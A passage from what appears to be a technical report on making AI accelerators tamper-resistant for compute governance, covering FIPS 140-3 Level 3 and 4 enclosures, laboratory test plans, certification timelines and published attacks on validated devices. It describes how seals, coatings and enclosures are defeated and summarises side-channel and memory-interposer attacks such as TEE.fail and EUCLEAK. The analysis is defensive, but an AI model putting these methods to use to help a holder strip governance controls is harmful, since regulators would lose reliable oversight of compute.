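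Another option is a physically unclonable function based on the enclosure. The module would derive its secret from the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall, so cutting the wall would destroy the secret even without a battery. But deriving the secret might take seconds, and Petrie and Aarne suggest the enclosure may still need active sensors that respond within about a millisecond.

To allow for cooling, the sensing layer could sit between the chip and the cold plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well, or it could enclose both. Air could pass through a metal foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat through the wall to a second loop outside.

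Because a holder may simply want to remove the restrictions, Petrie and Aarne propose that tampering permanently disable the accelerator. Charged capacitors could send a destructive voltage into the chip, or the chip could change bits in one-time-programmable memory that it needs to run. Their most drastic suggestion is to place a small charge of nanothermite, which burns at very high temperature, on the surface of the chip. Level 4 requires only that the module erase its SSPs in response to tampering.

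Petrie and Aarne judge that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", and they cannot say what each compromised unit would cost. Their development plan begins with a tamper-evident enclosure based on existing techniques, which they estimate would take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt to data-center accelerators. They give tamper resistance a lower priority and suggest a separate project for a highly secure tamper-responsive enclosure if a promising approach emerges. FlexHEG is therefore a good source of ideas for a Level 4 accelerator, but it does not show that anyone can build one.

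### Three places to put the envelope

| Route | What Level 4 would cover | Main obstacle | Closest validated module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the package | Compute dies, HBM and the wiring between them | Heat above, solder balls below | None of those described above |
| Around the board | The whole card, including voltage regulators | Cooling and repair | IBM 4770, ENFORCER R1 |
| Around a separate guard chip | The keys and the code that uses them | Tying the guard to the accelerator | IBM 4770, on a larger scale |

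#### Inside the package

An envelope inside the package would leave the attacker very little room to work. It would also protect the links between the compute dies and the HBM, and give every customer the same protection regardless of the board.

The battery-backed key memory should probably go on a small separate die made with an older manufacturing process, because memory made with the most advanced processes leaks too much current to run for years on a battery. The battery can be on the board. If the holder disconnects it while the accelerator is off, the keys are erased.

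This route would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. They did not estimate the time to design a Level 4 envelope, which could well take longer than an ordinary change to a chip. The vendor could probably use a coating instead only if the CMVP classed the package as a single chip.

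#### Around the board

An envelope around the board avoids most of the problems with soldering and connections. The manufacturer can close it after all the parts are in place, and only the card's connectors have to pass through it. With the voltage regulators inside, 700 W can enter at 12 V and about 58 A, instead of at 0.8 V and 875 A. Enclosing the regulators also prevents the holder from tampering with them.

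Heat is easier to manage because the sensing layer can cover a larger area. If a metal plate spread 700 W evenly over 270 mm by 110 mm, a plastic film 0.1 mm thick would add about 20 °C. That is about a third of the roughly 60 °C available between the silicon and the coolant, which leaves enough for a working design, especially at 350 W.

Running coolant straight through the wall would make cooling easier but weaken security. To remove 1,200 W while warming by 10 °C, water has to flow at about 1.7 liters per minute, which would need a tube around 6 mm wide. An attacker could push a probe through a hole that size. The closed loop that Petrie and Aarne describe avoids the hole but needs a pump inside the envelope, where nobody can replace it.

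Repair becomes a bigger problem as the enclosure grows. If each accelerator independently has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is 34 percent in a sealed enclosure of 8 and 98 percent in one of 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can keep working after a few failures. For a first product, a sealed card with one accelerator seems more practical.

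#### Around a guard chip

By far the easiest way to put a Level 4 certified module on an accelerator card is to add a separate guard chip. The guard would hold the attestation key and sign reports, while the accelerator stayed outside the Level 4 boundary. Because the guard needs little power, its maker can wrap it in a tamper-detection envelope or, if it is a single chip, probably use a hard coating.

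But the certificate would cover only the guard, which would still sign false data from the accelerator. The holder might also disconnect the guard, so the accelerator has to depend on it to run. For example, the guard could supply the key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware. If all units used the same firmware, an attacker who extracted a decrypted copy from one could try to run it on the rest. If a weakness in the accelerator's own firmware check let that copy run, the other accelerators would no longer need their guards.

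Alternatively, the accelerator could require a new signed permission from the guard every hour. The circuit that checks the signature would be on the accelerator, outside the Level 4 boundary, where the holder could attack it with a voltage glitch. FlexHEG's interlock, a component through which all the accelerator's data must pass, would be harder to bypass. But FlexHEG puts the interlock and the accelerator in the same enclosure, because otherwise the holder could connect to the accelerator directly.

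A guard chip would still make it hard to copy the attestation key into ordinary computers. A regulator could therefore rely on the guard chip to count devices, but would need more protection on the accelerator before trusting reports of what it had computed.

### Is Level 4 worth attempting?

The argument for Level 4 is that it stops the holder from experimenting freely. At Level 3, he can examine a package for months without triggering anything, as long as he avoids any covers. At Level 4, a wrong cut destroys the keys, so he loses an accelerator with each mistake and may learn very little from it. Level 4 also requires protection against induced faults, which is another point in its favor.

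The high price of accelerators leaves room for substantial spending on protection. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate an added cost of 1 to 2 percent in typical cases, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with high-level support. For a $30,000 accelerator, these come to $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively. An envelope, a battery and a heat-spreading plate could plausibly fit within the $6,000.

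The main argument against a Level 4 package is that false alarms and flat batteries would destroy working accelerators. In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 units, about 100 false alarms a year would cost $3 million at $30,000 per unit. Operators would press for less sensitive sensors, which would help attackers. The envelope also may not stop the most capable holders of the accelerators. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, nobody had publicly broken the Level 4 devices then on sale, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor through its software. The shortage of public attacks is weak evidence that the devices are secure, because they are rare and their makers are secretive.

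Level 4 looks realistic for a guard chip, possible for a sealed card and unlikely for a package in the next few years. If a government wants to protect the accelerator as well as its keys, the sealed card is the version worth funding. IBM's cards and the ENFORCER have already solved the sensing and erasure problems. The remaining work is mostly on cooling and reliability, which engineers can test on a prototype without waiting for a new generation of chips.

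## How a laboratory tests the module, and what it takes

Validation begins when a vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory. According to NIST's management manual, the vendor then submits its documents and either sends the module to the laboratory or sets it up for testing at the vendor's site. An accelerator vendor will probably do both, because the laboratory can cut into a package on any workbench but is unlikely to have the powerful cooling and hundreds of amperes needed to run a large accelerator.

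### Documents, samples and early questions

In a talk for the testing company Lightship Security, Lawlor (2025) listed what a Level 1 validation needs: design documents, the choice of algorithms, a description of the entropy source with samples of its output, source code for review, and support for the tests. A Level 3 hardware module also needs mechanical drawings, specifications for its resins and adhesives, a stated temperature range, and working samples for the tester to destroy.

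If the tester finds a fault, the vendor has to correct it and resubmit the module. A software company might do this in a week. But if a package's lid comes off too easily, the vendor may have to choose a new adhesive, assemble new packages and check that they survive normal use, which could take months. It makes sense to attack a few packages in-house before signing the contract.

The laboratory can also ask the CMVP how the standard applies to an unusual module, and an accelerator vendor should have the laboratory do this early. The CMVP must approve any departure from the test steps before the laboratory submits its report. NIST may charge extra if the review takes a lot more work because the laboratory didn't ask a question beforehand.

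### Algorithm and entropy tests

The laboratory has to complete separate validations of the module's algorithms and its source of randomness before it can submit a report. In an algorithm test, the module processes a set of inputs and the tester compares its outputs with the known answers.

An encryption engine deep inside an accelerator may have no interface for feeding it these inputs. In that case, NIST allows testing on a modified module with extra test access or in a simulator, which runs the actual hardware design code. It does not accept an emulator, which only imitates the module's behavior. A vendor can use the simulator to begin algorithm tests before it has a chip, but tests of how the finished module operates must use the physical module.

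NIST introduced separate certificates for entropy sources in April 2022, and a new module must cite one. A stricter rule on noise sources applies from 2027. It can affect a project already under way, because a report must meet the requirements in force on the day the laboratory submits it.

### The tester's tools

Section 6.2 of NIST's manual suggests tools for the physical tests:

- For cutting and prying: craft knives, a razor saw, a rotary tool with drilling and grinding bits, chisels, a hammer, files, pliers and small screwdrivers.
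- For inspection: a magnifying glass, dental picks and mirrors, and a strong lamp with wavelengths of 400 to 750 nm.
- For heat, cold and chemicals: a heat gun, spray coolant, a temperature chamber, and goggles and gloves.
- For electrical work: a multimeter, a variable power supply, and an oscilloscope or logic analyzer.

These are examples, and a laboratory can choose other tools. But the list includes no microscope, laser, X-ray machine, precision mill or focused ion beam, which can cut and reconnect individual wires on a chip. A good hobby workshop would have most of the listed tools. A Level 3 pass is therefore best understood to mean that the module resists a determined person with hand tools and power tools, but the holder of a governed accelerator might rent time in a failure-analysis laboratory.

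### How the physical tests work

The opacity test leaves the sample intact, so it can come first. The tester shines a lamp at the coating, into vents and along seams, and looks inside with a magnifying glass and mirrors. The module passes if the tester cannot see how it is built.

Section 7.3.A of the Implementation Guidance covers seals. The tester tries to remove a seal in one piece, for example by picking at an edge, warming the adhesive, chilling it until it turns brittle, or applying a solvent. If the seal comes off whole, the tester tries to put it back. A seal that comes off easily still passes if every attempt leaves a visible mark. The tester should follow the vendor's instructions for applying the seals, including the curing time, because an adhesive may behave differently after setting for an hour than after a day.

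Section 7.3.B covers hard coatings. The tester attacks the coating at both ends of the vendor's stated temperature range. The resin might flake off under a chisel when cold or peel away under a knife when warm. After each attempt, the tester looks for exposed circuits and checks whether the module still works. A coating that gives way still passes if the module stops working.

The tester opens each cover and door, with the power on and with it off, and checks that the unprotected SSPs are gone. The tester also pushes wires and picks into the vents to check that they can't reach the circuits. A careful tester would also try to open a cover without tripping its switch, by lifting the cover very slowly or sliding in a thin blade to hold the switch down. Testers probably differ in how hard they try such tricks.

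For the zeroization test, NIST permits a test harness or a modified module that provokes an error, but nobody may change the code or circuitry that produces the response. A vendor could therefore bring out a wire that shows when a cover switch opens, but could not replace the erasing circuit with a test version. If the key is stored in fuses, the tester cannot easily inspect them and must rely largely on design documents and on checking that any operation that needs the key fails.

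In an EFP test, the tester pushes the temperature or voltage past each threshold to trigger the module's response. In an EFT test, the tester gradually moves the temperature or voltage out of the normal range while the module runs. These are the only physical tests that a tester may supervise remotely. The vendor's engineers can run the equipment at their own site while the tester watches by video, verifies the module's boundary and version at the start of each session, and keeps a recording. This suits accelerators because the vendor already has the cooling and power to run them.

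#### Testing a Level 4 envelope

At Level 4, the tester drills, mills, grinds or dissolves the envelope at chosen points and then checks that the keys are gone. A successful test can use up a module, as it would with IBM's cards.

The tester needs the design drawings to choose the points, because a few random holes would prove little. Suppose the tester drills n holes at random places and the envelope detects all of them. At 95 percent confidence, the largest share p of the surface where a hole could still go unnoticed satisfies

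(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten holes, p is about 26 percent. Reducing p to 5 percent would take 59 holes, and perhaps 59 modules. A tester who knows where the seams, corners and cable exits are can learn more from far fewer samples.

Protection against induced faults is harder to test with the suggested tools, which include a variable power supply but nothing that can fire a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2025), a copy of NIST's list of modules under test, shows that a version of the IBM 4770 entered testing under FIPS 140-3 on January 14, 2025. If IBM seeks Level 4 again, the module's security policy should describe its protection against induced faults and may provide an example.

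### How much effort a pass represents

A FIPS 140-3 laboratory records only whether the module met each requirement. Section 6.2 sets no number of hours for an attack, though some other certification schemes score the time, skill and equipment an attack requires.

In practice, money limits the laboratory's effort. The vendor pays the laboratory and supplies the samples, and the laboratory has little commercial reason to keep attacking a lid that has already survived two weeks of testing. The CMVP reviews the laboratory's report, so it may not notice that a tester was too gentle.

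NIST gives laboratories penalty points for poor submissions, including 5 when a security flaw or a deliberate misrepresentation of the module comes to light. If a laboratory accumulates 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends suspending its accreditation for this work, so three such cases would be enough. These penalties should discourage carelessness, but only about weaknesses that somebody later discovers.

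Automation won't help much with physical security testing. NIST is working on software that checks test evidence automatically, but NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream* excludes physical security tests from the project's scope.

### A test plan for a Level 3 package

Suppose a vendor wants physical Level 3 for a whole accelerator package, which it declares as a multiple-chip embedded module. The plan below rests on these assumptions:

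- The package has a bonded copper lid and a cavity full of hard epoxy, with no covers, seals or vents.
- The stated range is 0 to 100 °C for operation and −40 to 85 °C for storage and distribution.
- The vendor chooses EFT for temperature and voltage, and the package shuts down at −20 °C and at 110 °C.
- The package draws 700 W at full load but only 100 W when it runs little more than its security functions.
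- It has four separate supply lines.

The number of packages is also an assumption, since the laboratory would settle it with the vendor.

| Test | Conditions | Packages | Likely losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Visible light | None extra | None |
| Prying off the lid | −40, 25 and 100 °C | 3 | 3 |
| Cutting a window beside the dies | −40, 25 and 100 °C | 3 | 3 |
| Digging into the seam | −40, 25 and 100 °C | 3 | 3 |
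| Milling through the substrate | −40, 25 and 100 °C | 3 | 3 |
| Repeats of unclear results | As needed | 3 | 3 |
| EFT for temperature | Down to −20 °C, up to 110 °C | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| EFT for voltage | Four lines, each up and down | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Zeroization | Room temperature | 2 | 2, if erasure is permanent |

The tests take 21 packages in total, and the vendor would lose 17 to 21 of them. At $30,000 each, all 21 would sell for $630,000, although they cost the vendor less to make. For the cutting tests, the vendor could use packages that failed production tests because of faulty arithmetic circuits. The laboratory would have to agree that a working security processor is enough to show that the module still functions.

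#### Temperature while cutting

A package taken out of a cold chamber warms up quickly. A copper lid 55 mm square and 2 mm thick weighs about 54 g and has a heat capacity of about 21 J/K. If the rest of the package adds 14 J/K, the total is 35 J/K. Still air removes or supplies roughly 10 W per square meter for each degree of difference, and the two faces together measure 0.00605 m². The time constant is then

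35 / (10 × 0.00605) ≈ 580 seconds

A package at −40 °C in a 25 °C room would warm by about 6 °C in the first minute, and friction from a drill would warm it further. The tester should therefore clamp it to a cold plate during the attack, and to a hot plate for the tests at 100 °C. The clamp should hold the substrate without supporting the lid, because supporting the lid would make it seem stronger than it is.

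#### Power and cooling

After each attack, the tester must check whether the package still works. A package with a damaged lid can't shed much heat, so the vendor should supply a test board that starts only the security processor.

The EFT runs draw 125 A (100 W at 0.8 V), compared with 875 A at full load. A cable and socket with 0.1 mΩ of resistance would lose 12.5 mV at 125 A, so the laboratory should measure the voltage at the package rather than at the power supply. Plain water would freeze in the cold run, but an equal mixture of water and glycol stays liquid well below −20 °C.

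If each attack takes half a day, each EFT run takes a day, and setup and the remaining tests take a week, physical testing will take about 23 working days. Even if it takes twice that long, it should be a small part of the project's total time, provided the package passes.

#### Evidence from the vendor

The vendor would have to prepare at least the following:

- drawings and cross-sections that show the route of every wire carrying SSPs;
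- hardness and temperature data for the epoxy and the lid adhesive;
- a list of excluded components, with reasons;
- a list of SSPs, with the location of each and an explanation of why erasure finishes in time;
- the shutdown thresholds and the normal range of each supply line;
- production records showing that the samples match the packages on sale.

The vendor should try the substrate test first, because the substrate is the package's weak point and the wiring is still easy to change then.

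### The report, the review and the fees

The laboratory enters its results in a NIST tool called Web Cryptik and must answer every test step separately. Once the CMVP accepts the submission, the report waits for a reviewer, who sends comments to the laboratory. The reviewer and the laboratory then correspond until no comments remain. NIST puts a report on hold if the laboratory takes more than 90 days to respond and drops it after 180. It may also drop a module that has not finished within two years of the start of its review, and the vendor then has to start again and pay a new fee.

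NIST's fee depends on the type of submission, and NIST lists the amounts on a separate web page. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security charges nothing, and the laboratory's own price is set in its contract. According to NIST, no review begins until the laboratory has paid the fee. The laboratory cannot change the module's overall level after billing starts, so a vendor that wants to settle for Level 2 has to decide before then.

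NIST may bill an accelerator vendor a second charge if the module has new technology, a new type of fabrication or unusual complexity, even if the laboratory has made no mistakes. A package with several dies and stacked memory could well qualify. If a card relies on a separately validated security processor, the CMVP may also hold the card's report until the processor has its own certificate.

Queue times seem to have fallen a great deal since 2025. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in September 2025, with about 15 people working across the program. The program had completed seven validations in August and September, and at that rate clearing the list would have taken more than five years. The CMVP told laboratories that it would review some simpler modules less fully, aiming for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026.

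Certificate numbers suggest the pace did pick up. NIST issued #5331 on June 16, 2026 and #5446 on July 28, which makes 115 certificates in six weeks if the numbers have no gaps. The review of Nvidia's Vera PSC module also began after a wait of only 22 days, though one module is weak evidence.

### The H100's 29 months

Nvidia's H100 entered the list of modules under test on February 22, 2024, according to sec-certs. NIST dates the H100's certificate, #5446, to July 28, 2026, a little over 29 months later. The full process took longer if Nvidia signed its contract with the laboratory before the listing.

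Most of that time passed before the CMVP had a report to review. A later copy of the list, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* with entries up to September 16, 2025, still includes the H100. A module leaves this list when the laboratory submits its report, so testing apparently lasted almost 19 months or more. That leaves at most about ten and a half months for the CMVP, little more than a third of the wait. The entry may have been out of date, however, because NIST's manual calls for removing entries after 18 months and the H100's was already past that limit.

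Corsec's announcement does not explain the delay. Apple was faster with version 18.3 of its Secure Key Store, which meets Level 3 for physical security. The module entered the list on December 17, 2024, and its certificate numbers fall between those of certificates dated March 2026 and June 16, 2026, so it took roughly 15 to 18 months to go from listing to certificate. Apple has validated many versions of this module, so validation of a company's first accelerator is unlikely to go as smoothly.

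Both periods are long compared with the interval between accelerator generations. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022 and its next architecture, Blackwell, in March 2024, less than a month after the H100 appeared on the list. At roughly one new generation a year, two more can arrive in 29 months. The H100's design was more than four years old when it got its certificate, and a buyer who needed a validated Nvidia accelerator in the summer of 2026 would have had to accept a design of that age.

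### Changes after the certificate

A full certificate lasts five years. NIST's 2025 manual also describes interim certificates, which last two years and rely more on the laboratory's work and less on the CMVP's review. A buyer can recognize an interim certificate by its earlier end date.

Vendors rarely leave a product unchanged for that long, and NIST has 12 types of submission for new and altered modules. These matter most for an accelerator:

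| Change | Submission type | Laboratory work | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lid or resin, same operation | Physical Enclosure | Full physical tests of the new enclosure | Same number and end date |
| Fix for a published vulnerability | CVE | Affected tests and a set of standard repeats | Same number and end date |
| Less than 30 percent of security functions change | Update | Affected tests and a larger set of repeats | New number and new term |
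| Same security block in a new chip | Port Sub Chip | The larger set of repeats; physical requirements at Level 1 | New number, old end date |
| Higher level in any area, or new embodiment | Full Submission | All tests | New number and new term |

The enclosure route would apply if a supplier discontinued the lid adhesive. The laboratory has to test the new enclosure in full and, at Levels 2 to 4, submit an updated physical test report. The change must not affect how the module operates, and the existing certificate must still be active.

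After a vulnerability is fixed, the old firmware version is normally removed from the certificate. An operator who delays the update may then be running an unvalidated accelerator without having changed anything on it.

The porting route for moving a security block to the next generation of chips covers physical security only at Level 1. On a plain reading, a block with physical Level 3 in one accelerator would drop to Level 1 in its successor, and raising the level again would require a full submission.

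An update may be a better choice. NIST applies the 30 percent limit separately to algorithms, SSPs, services, self-tests and the states of the module's control logic, and changes to the die or the lid do not count toward any of them. A new accelerator with nearly the same security functions could therefore qualify if it had the same embodiment and security levels. The laboratory would still have to repeat the physical tests that the new hardware affects, and its report would wait in the same queue as reports on entirely new modules.

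A vendor can sometimes list several versions of a product on one certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* page sets out which tests a laboratory must repeat when the versions differ, for example in their memory devices or input and output ports. This could help a vendor that buys HBM from more than one supplier.

Reusing the results of destructive tests could reduce the number of samples a vendor has to build for a second product. On September 2, 2025, NIST added entry 7.A, "Reusability of Physical Security Test Evidence," to its FIPS 140-3 implementation guidance. The entry's number places it under the physical security clause as a whole, so it probably applies to every embodiment. An accelerator vendor should ask its laboratory how 7.A applies before building those samples. Its contract with the laboratory should also guarantee it a copy of the physical test report, because a different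 laboratory will need that report to handle most later hardware changes.

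## How validated devices have fared in use

In most of the public cases where researchers extracted secrets from validated devices, they did not attack the enclosure. They used the device's own commands, software on the host computer, or measurements of the device as it ran. The physical security requirements cover none of these methods, so a higher physical level would not have helped.

| Device and year of disclosure | Certification | What an attacker could obtain | Did a FIPS physical requirement cover the failure? |
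|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 coprocessor, 2001 | FIPS 140-1, physical Level 4 (for example #121) | Bank keys, including those that generate PINs | No; the fault was in unvalidated banking software |
| UK payment terminals, 2008 | Payment-industry schemes | Card details and PINs | FIPS did not apply |
| Encrypted USB drives, 2009 | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | The files on the drive | No; the fault was in a program on the host |
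| SafeNet PSI-E2 card, 2019 | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 (#2434) | Every key, and lasting control of the card | No; the faults were in firmware |
| ST33 security chip, 2019 | FIPS 140-2 Level 2 | A signing key | No; the chip leaked it through timing |
| YubiKey 5 token, 2024 | FIPS edition at physical Level 3 | A signing key | No; the chip leaked it through electromagnetic emissions |
| Intel and AMD server processors, 2025 | No FIPS physical level at issue | Attestation keys | No; the memory was outside the protected chip |

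These cases are not a fair sample of possible attacks. A researcher can look for software bugs with a single device, while an attack on an enclosure may destroy many. Enclosures may have survived partly because few people with a reason to publish have tried to break them.

### Faulty software behind a sound enclosure

The IBM 4758 was the first device of its kind to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140-1. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes the card as hard to attack physically, with potting, a protective membrane, and temperature and X-ray sensors. Banks used it with IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), a set of commands for financial work that came free with the card.

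Clayton and Bond (2003) set out to exploit flaws that Bond had already found in the CCA. They describe an attack in a simulated bank, intended to extract a PIN derivation key, from which a thief can calculate the PINs of thousands of customers. The CCA was supposed to require two people to combine their permissions for sensitive work, but one insider could carry out this attack alone, with permissions that perhaps three or four people in a bank would have.

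The validation covered the card's hardware, firmware and operating system but not the CCA. The Cambridge researchers accepted that they had not broken the validation. They asked what the validation was worth to a bank if the vendor could exclude the commands the bank used, and concluded that "IBM and FIPS need to rethink how FIPS validation is used in marketing."

A governed accelerator has the same weak point if software outside the boundary can have the security processor sign false reports.

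The encrypted USB drives had an even simpler fault. In December 2009 the German company SySS showed that it could read the files on several SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston drives without the password. According to Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010), a program on the host computer checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking message that was always the same. Anyone who could make the program send that message could read the files without breaking the drives' 256-bit AES encryption, which was sound.

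Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that the drives were certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 2. Reports differ on which models were certified. Nextgov lists the affected Kingston drives as uncertified, while IEEE Spectrum lists them as certified. Kingston recalled its drives, and Verbatim and SanDisk issued software updates.

NIST's initial analysis placed the fault in the software that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified. NIST said it would consider changing the certification process, but it had not revoked the certificates when Nextgov reported on the flaw. Even a physical Level 4 enclosure would have made no difference, because the drive was executing a command it accepted as valid.

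#### A Level 3 card with faults in its own firmware

The 2019 work on the SafeNet ProtectServer Internal Express 2 (PSI-E2) is more worrying for FIPS because the faulty code ran on the card itself. The PSI-E2 is a hardware security module, a key-storage card like Entrust's nShield 5s. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 2434* (2015) lists it as multiple-chip embedded, with Level 3 in every applicable area. An accelerator card is also multiple-chip embedded.

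In *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, report 14 vulnerabilities in a card they do not name, all involving errors in how the firmware handled memory. An attacker who controlled the host computer could take over the card without a password, copy every key, and make the keys it later generated predictable. The attacker could also install a backdoor that survived a full firmware update.

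In June 2019 the manufacturer, Gemalto, confirmed which product the researchers had attacked, according to CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019). Neither Ledger nor CERT-EU gives the firmware version, so it may not be the version on certificate #2434.

The card's FIPS 140-2 certificate gave Level 3 ratings to the areas covering operator authentication and firmware loading, but the attack defeated both functions. A laboratory can check that a card rejects a wrong password and an unsigned update and still easily miss a bug that only a malformed message triggers.

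After Gemalto fixed the faults, the PSI-E2 received another Level 3 certificate. NIST's *Certificate #3564*, dated November 15, 2019, lists newer firmware but the same hardware version. It doesn't show whether that firmware contained the fixes, but the unchanged hardware suggests that the faults weren't in the card's physical protection.

Ledger started by assuming an attacker who controls the host but has no password for the card. The holder of a governed accelerator is in that position as soon as it arrives, and can rewrite the driver and send the security processor any message. A backdoor would be especially useful to the holder, because a regulator might wrongly believe that a firmware update had fixed a compromised accelerator.

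### Secrets that leaked while the device worked

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that stores a computer's keys and signs reports about its software, much as an accelerator's security processor does. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues measured how long several TPMs took to produce signatures. They recovered a private key from STMicroelectronics' ST33, which was certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 2, using about 40,000 signatures collected in about 80 minutes.

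Each signature of this type uses a new secret number, and the ST33 finished slightly sooner when that number began with zeros. About one number in 256 begins with eight zero bits. The researchers needed only the 35 fastest signatures to calculate the key. If each revealed eight bits, together they gave 280 bits, slightly more than the key's 256.

Researchers extracted a key from Intel's firmware TPM, which runs on a controller in the chipset, in 4 minutes using about 1,250 signatures. They took a little over five hours to extract a key over a network from a server that used Intel's TPM. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics supplied a new version of its TPM chip that resisted the attack.

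No FIPS physical requirement covered the leak, since the researchers did not have to touch the chip. But the ST33 also had a Common Criteria certificate based on a protection profile that explicitly required resistance to timing attacks. The failure is therefore evidence about laboratory testing in general as well as about gaps in FIPS, and a regulator can't assume that a device has no leak just because it was tested for one.

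Five years later, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab found a similar fault in Infineon's cryptographic library and named the attack EUCLEAK. One step in producing a signature took a variable amount of time, and a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements close to the chip revealed enough to recover the key. The fault had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. Moghimi and colleagues had noticed uneven timing in an Infineon TPM in 2019 but found no way to exploit it.

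Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small token for logging in to websites and other services. With the stolen cryptographic key, an attacker could make a working copy of the token. The token Roche used was not the FIPS edition, but Infosecurity Magazine lists the YubiKey 5 FIPS Series among the affected products. NIST gives the module in that series physical Level 3 and lists its hardware as an Infineon SLE78 chip. Yubico's *YubiKey 5 FIPS Series Features* gives the module's overall level as 1 or 2, depending on the configuration.

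Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the severity as moderate, partly because an attacker needs physical possession and specialized equipment. That is reasonable for a login token, because its owner would probably notice it was gone. The holder of a governed accelerator already has the device and can buy or rent the equipment. Kondziela's *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) reports that in late 2024 somebody asked the security company NCC Group to reproduce EUCLEAK, so people already commission this kind of attack.

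Yubico replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware 5.7. NIST's *Certificate #5291* covers a newer version of the module under FIPS 140-3. It again lists physical security at Level 3 and marks non-invasive security as not applicable. The physical level alone therefore does not distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one.

### Seals and payment terminals

Seals have a poor record of resisting physical tampering, which is their whole purpose. Roger Johnston's vulnerability assessment team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne National Laboratory, studied more than 200 kinds of seal, used on things such as cargo and nuclear material. The team found ways to defeat them, generally within minutes and with cheap tools.

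In Johnston's work, defeating a seal means opening it and then resealing or replacing it so that an inspector following the usual procedure finds nothing wrong. Tearing a seal off does not count, because an inspector would notice. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on the inspector as well as the seal, since someone who knows what traces that attack leaves may find tampering that they would miss with a quick look.

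The FIPS physical requirements cover this failure, since a Level 2 seal has to show when someone has removed it. Most of the seals that Johnston's team studied were not on FIPS modules, so we can't tell from the results how often a certified seal would fail. But they are a reason to doubt a laboratory pass based on a few attempts by testers who may not specialize in seals.

Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret that disappears when someone opens them. The inspector asks for the secret instead of looking for damage, so an attacker can't succeed by repairing the surface. The same idea would suit a governed accelerator, because a regulator can check remotely that a key still works but would have to send someone to the site to inspect a sticker.

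In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two payment terminals that were widely used in Britain and had passed payment-industry evaluations. The terminals had tamper-detection circuits to protect their internal keys, but the researchers reached the data line between the card and the terminal without triggering those circuits. The line carried card details and PINs unencrypted.

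The tamper protection covered the terminal's keys but left the customer's data exposed. FIPS 140 did not apply to the terminal, but a narrow FIPS boundary could leave an accelerator's usage counters exposed in the same way.

### Memory outside the protected chip

Three studies in 2025 attacked trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor meant to keep a customer's data secret from the company running the machine. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it. A governed accelerator needs the same separation.

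The processors encrypt data before sending it to ordinary memory modules. In WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, researchers put a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot on the server's main board. They call this board an interposer, but it is unrelated to the interposer inside an accelerator package. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same location. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5, which current servers use. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the TEE.fail equipment below $1,000.

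*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM. For a key K, a memory address a and data m, the processor stores

C = E(K, a, m)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext C is the same both times. An observer can match repeated values to known data and gradually learn secrets without ever finding K. Adding a counter n that changes with every write prevents this:

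C = E(K, a, n, m)

The counters take up memory and slow the processor down. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, for example, would need 10 GB to protect 80 GB of data. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

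#### How the attack reached Nvidia's attestation

The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors that Intel still rated as fully up to date. Those keys also matter to Nvidia's confidential computing, which extends the protected area from the processor to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote customer checks a signed statement from the processor about the virtual machine together with a signed report from the GPU.

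An attacker who has the processor's key can sign a false statement about the virtual machine. The TEE.fail researchers stole such a key, ran GPU work outside the protected environment, and still passed Nvidia's attestation. They did not steal the GPU's key, so this is not evidence that anyone can extract a key from an Nvidia die. But the GPU's report did not prevent the processor's false statement from being accepted.

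Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for the same reason. A regulator should therefore not rely on a host processor's attestation when the holder owns the server.

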